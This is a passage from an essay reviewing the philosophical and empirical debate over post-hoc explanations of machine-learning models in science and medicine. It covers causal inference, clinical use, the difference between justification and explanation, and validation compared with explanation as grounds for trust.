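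An image of a sick patient lying in the position typical of healthy patients would show whether a network uses the patient's position or signs of the disease. No such image occurs naturally in this example, so someone has to alter an image or find a ward that puts all patients in the same position. Both require knowledge of the disease or the hospitals that the model and its explanation don't provide.

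Chemists can often make a new compound to test whether a model's rationale identifies the real cause of a molecule's activity. Suppose that every active compound in a library contains both a certain ring of atoms and a certain side group, but only the ring harms bacteria. A network could rely entirely on the side group and still predict perfectly for the whole library, and a faithful rationale would then point to the wrong part of the molecule. A chemist could expose the mistake by making one of these compounds without the side group and testing whether it still harms bacteria.

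The inference can fail even if the model is right about every possible case. Suppose two drugs act on the body in the same way, so their effect depends only on the total dose and equals (a + b)², where a and b are the two doses. A network might calculate a² + b² + 2ab, which is always equal. A faithful explanation would include a separate term, 2ab, that depends on both drugs together. A pharmacologist could easily conclude that the drugs react with each other, although the body responds only to their sum. Testing more doses would not correct this mistake, because the network predicts every dose's effect correctly. The pharmacologist would have to measure an intermediate step inside the body.

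A simple model could mislead in the same way. If a published formula contained the term 2ab, its users could follow every step and still draw the wrong conclusion about the drugs. A simple model leaves no doubt about what it computes, which makes shortcuts easier to find, but being readable is not evidence that the same computation occurs in nature.

Researchers could respond by building known causes into the model, so that it can only represent mechanisms of the right kind. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model may describe the real mechanism. But the explanation then only recovers structure that the researchers supplied when they designed the model.

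Oh and Jin conclude that explanations of reliable models can support claims about how a phenomenon might work, but cannot by themselves show how it does work. Even a claim about how it might work needs some support from existing theory, comparable systems or a possible test, because otherwise the feature the explanation highlights may be an accident of the training data. Wong and Collins stay within this limit in their antibiotic study. They describe their networks as "mechanism agnostic" and base their account of how the compounds kill bacteria on laboratory work.

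### Explanations for doctors

Unlike scientists, doctors often can't wait for an experiment before making a decision. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that approximate explanations can still be useful in these cases. An explanation may help a doctor predict how the model's output would change if the patient's data changed, and it may also improve the doctor's decisions or help justify them. They think critics are wrong to expect one tool to solve the whole problem of black boxes.

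The best evidence that post-hoc explanations help clinicians is an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions with the help of AI. Those who also saw saliency maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the predictions, and they were better at overruling wrong predictions. Other experiments with clinicians found much smaller gains or none, so a hospital would have to test whether its own doctors benefit. If they do, the explanations are worth displaying even if they don't accurately show how the model works. A map might help simply by making a radiologist look again at the right part of the lung, so the benefit wouldn't be a reason to believe that the map shows how the model works.

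The argument about justification is less convincing. Hatherley and colleagues point out that a good justification need not be the real reason for a decision. In their example, a manager rejects a proposal, citing a lack of money, but is really worried about how it would affect the manager's own role. Lack of money is a good reason, but the manager would still reject the proposal if the money were available. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that insincere justifications cannot reliably guide action. A patient who acted on one could end up like the borrower who pays off the wrong debt.

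Oh, like Hatherley and colleagues, replies to critics that human experts also give biased and inaccurate accounts of their own judgements, and that medicine relies on them. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands perfect explanations, but it does not show that a doctor already prone to overconfidence will make better decisions when given post-hoc explanations, which are another source of overconfidence.

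By contrast, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, caution against requiring explainability in medicine. They recommend thorough validation, on both the developers' own data and data from elsewhere, as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. A more recent review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, still finds that explanation methods are unstable, have limited fidelity and lack clinical validation.

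The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report of a talk by Ghassemi, endorses explanations for auditing and monitoring systems for flaws and biases, which is how DeGrave and colleagues used them. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanations but take concerns about their reliability seriously. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a doctor should use an explanation to make a decision about a single patient.

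### What justifies a decision

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that patients need a justification more than an explanation. They distinguish motivating reasons, which actually lead to a decision, from normative reasons, which show that it is a good one. Post-hoc methods are meant to provide motivating reasons but, in their view, usually fail to. A patient low in the queue for a kidney should instead hear why the ranking is fair. The hospital could cite how badly each patient needs a kidney, the chance that a transplant will succeed and the years of healthy life it may add, and could show that race played no part.

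They argue that understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Doctors prescribe paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain, because people have reason to trust the trials and institutions behind it. Babic and colleagues imagine a completely transparent algorithm for allocating organs that is fair except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. People would trust this algorithm less once they understood it.

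The sports car rule also shows why justification requires some knowledge of the model. If 1% of patients drive such cars, the rule changes roughly one allocation in a thousand, and an audit of outcomes by race, age and health would probably miss it. People can object to the rule only because they can read the algorithm. If the rule were hidden in a black box, an auditor would need an explanation or a lucky test to discover it. A hospital cannot honestly tell patients that a ranking rests only on acceptable factors until it knows which factors the model uses. Babic and colleagues favour simple models for critical decisions, but doubt that such models are practical for images, text and other complex data.

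### Trust from validation and trust from explanation

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity in medical models matters because it can prevent people from ensuring that a model works in new settings and from making good decisions with it. Validation and explanation help with the first problem in different ways.

When a model passes validation, doctors have evidence about its results that does not depend on any explanation and covers every feature the model uses, including ones nobody has thought of. But this evidence applies only to conditions like those of the tests. If a model works at 20 randomly chosen hospitals, one can be 95% confident only that it would fail at no more than about 14% of similar hospitals. A hospital where the model worked may also buy new scanners or position patients differently. The comparison with paracetamol is weak here because a tablet contains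 the same drug everywhere, whereas a model's inputs depend on local equipment and habits.

*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023) proposes that hospitals regularly validate models on their own patients. But Marconi and Cabitza (2025) found that studies of medical AI rarely test a model on outside data, so a doctor who wants to rely on validation may find that nobody has done it.

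A doctor who trusts a model because its explanations look sensible has to assume that the explanations are faithful and that a sensible-looking reason is a real sign of disease. If both assumptions hold, the doctor has a reason, which validation does not provide, to expect the model to succeed or fail where nobody has tested it. For example, once DeGrave and colleagues had confirmed that their networks relied on side markers, they could expect the networks to have trouble at any hospital with a different style of marker.

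Explanations are better at justifying distrust of a model than trust in it. One confirmed shortcut can be enough to reject a model, but a map that highlights the lungs does not show that the model has recognised disease there. Some of the maps for the faulty COVID-19 networks also highlighted the lungs.
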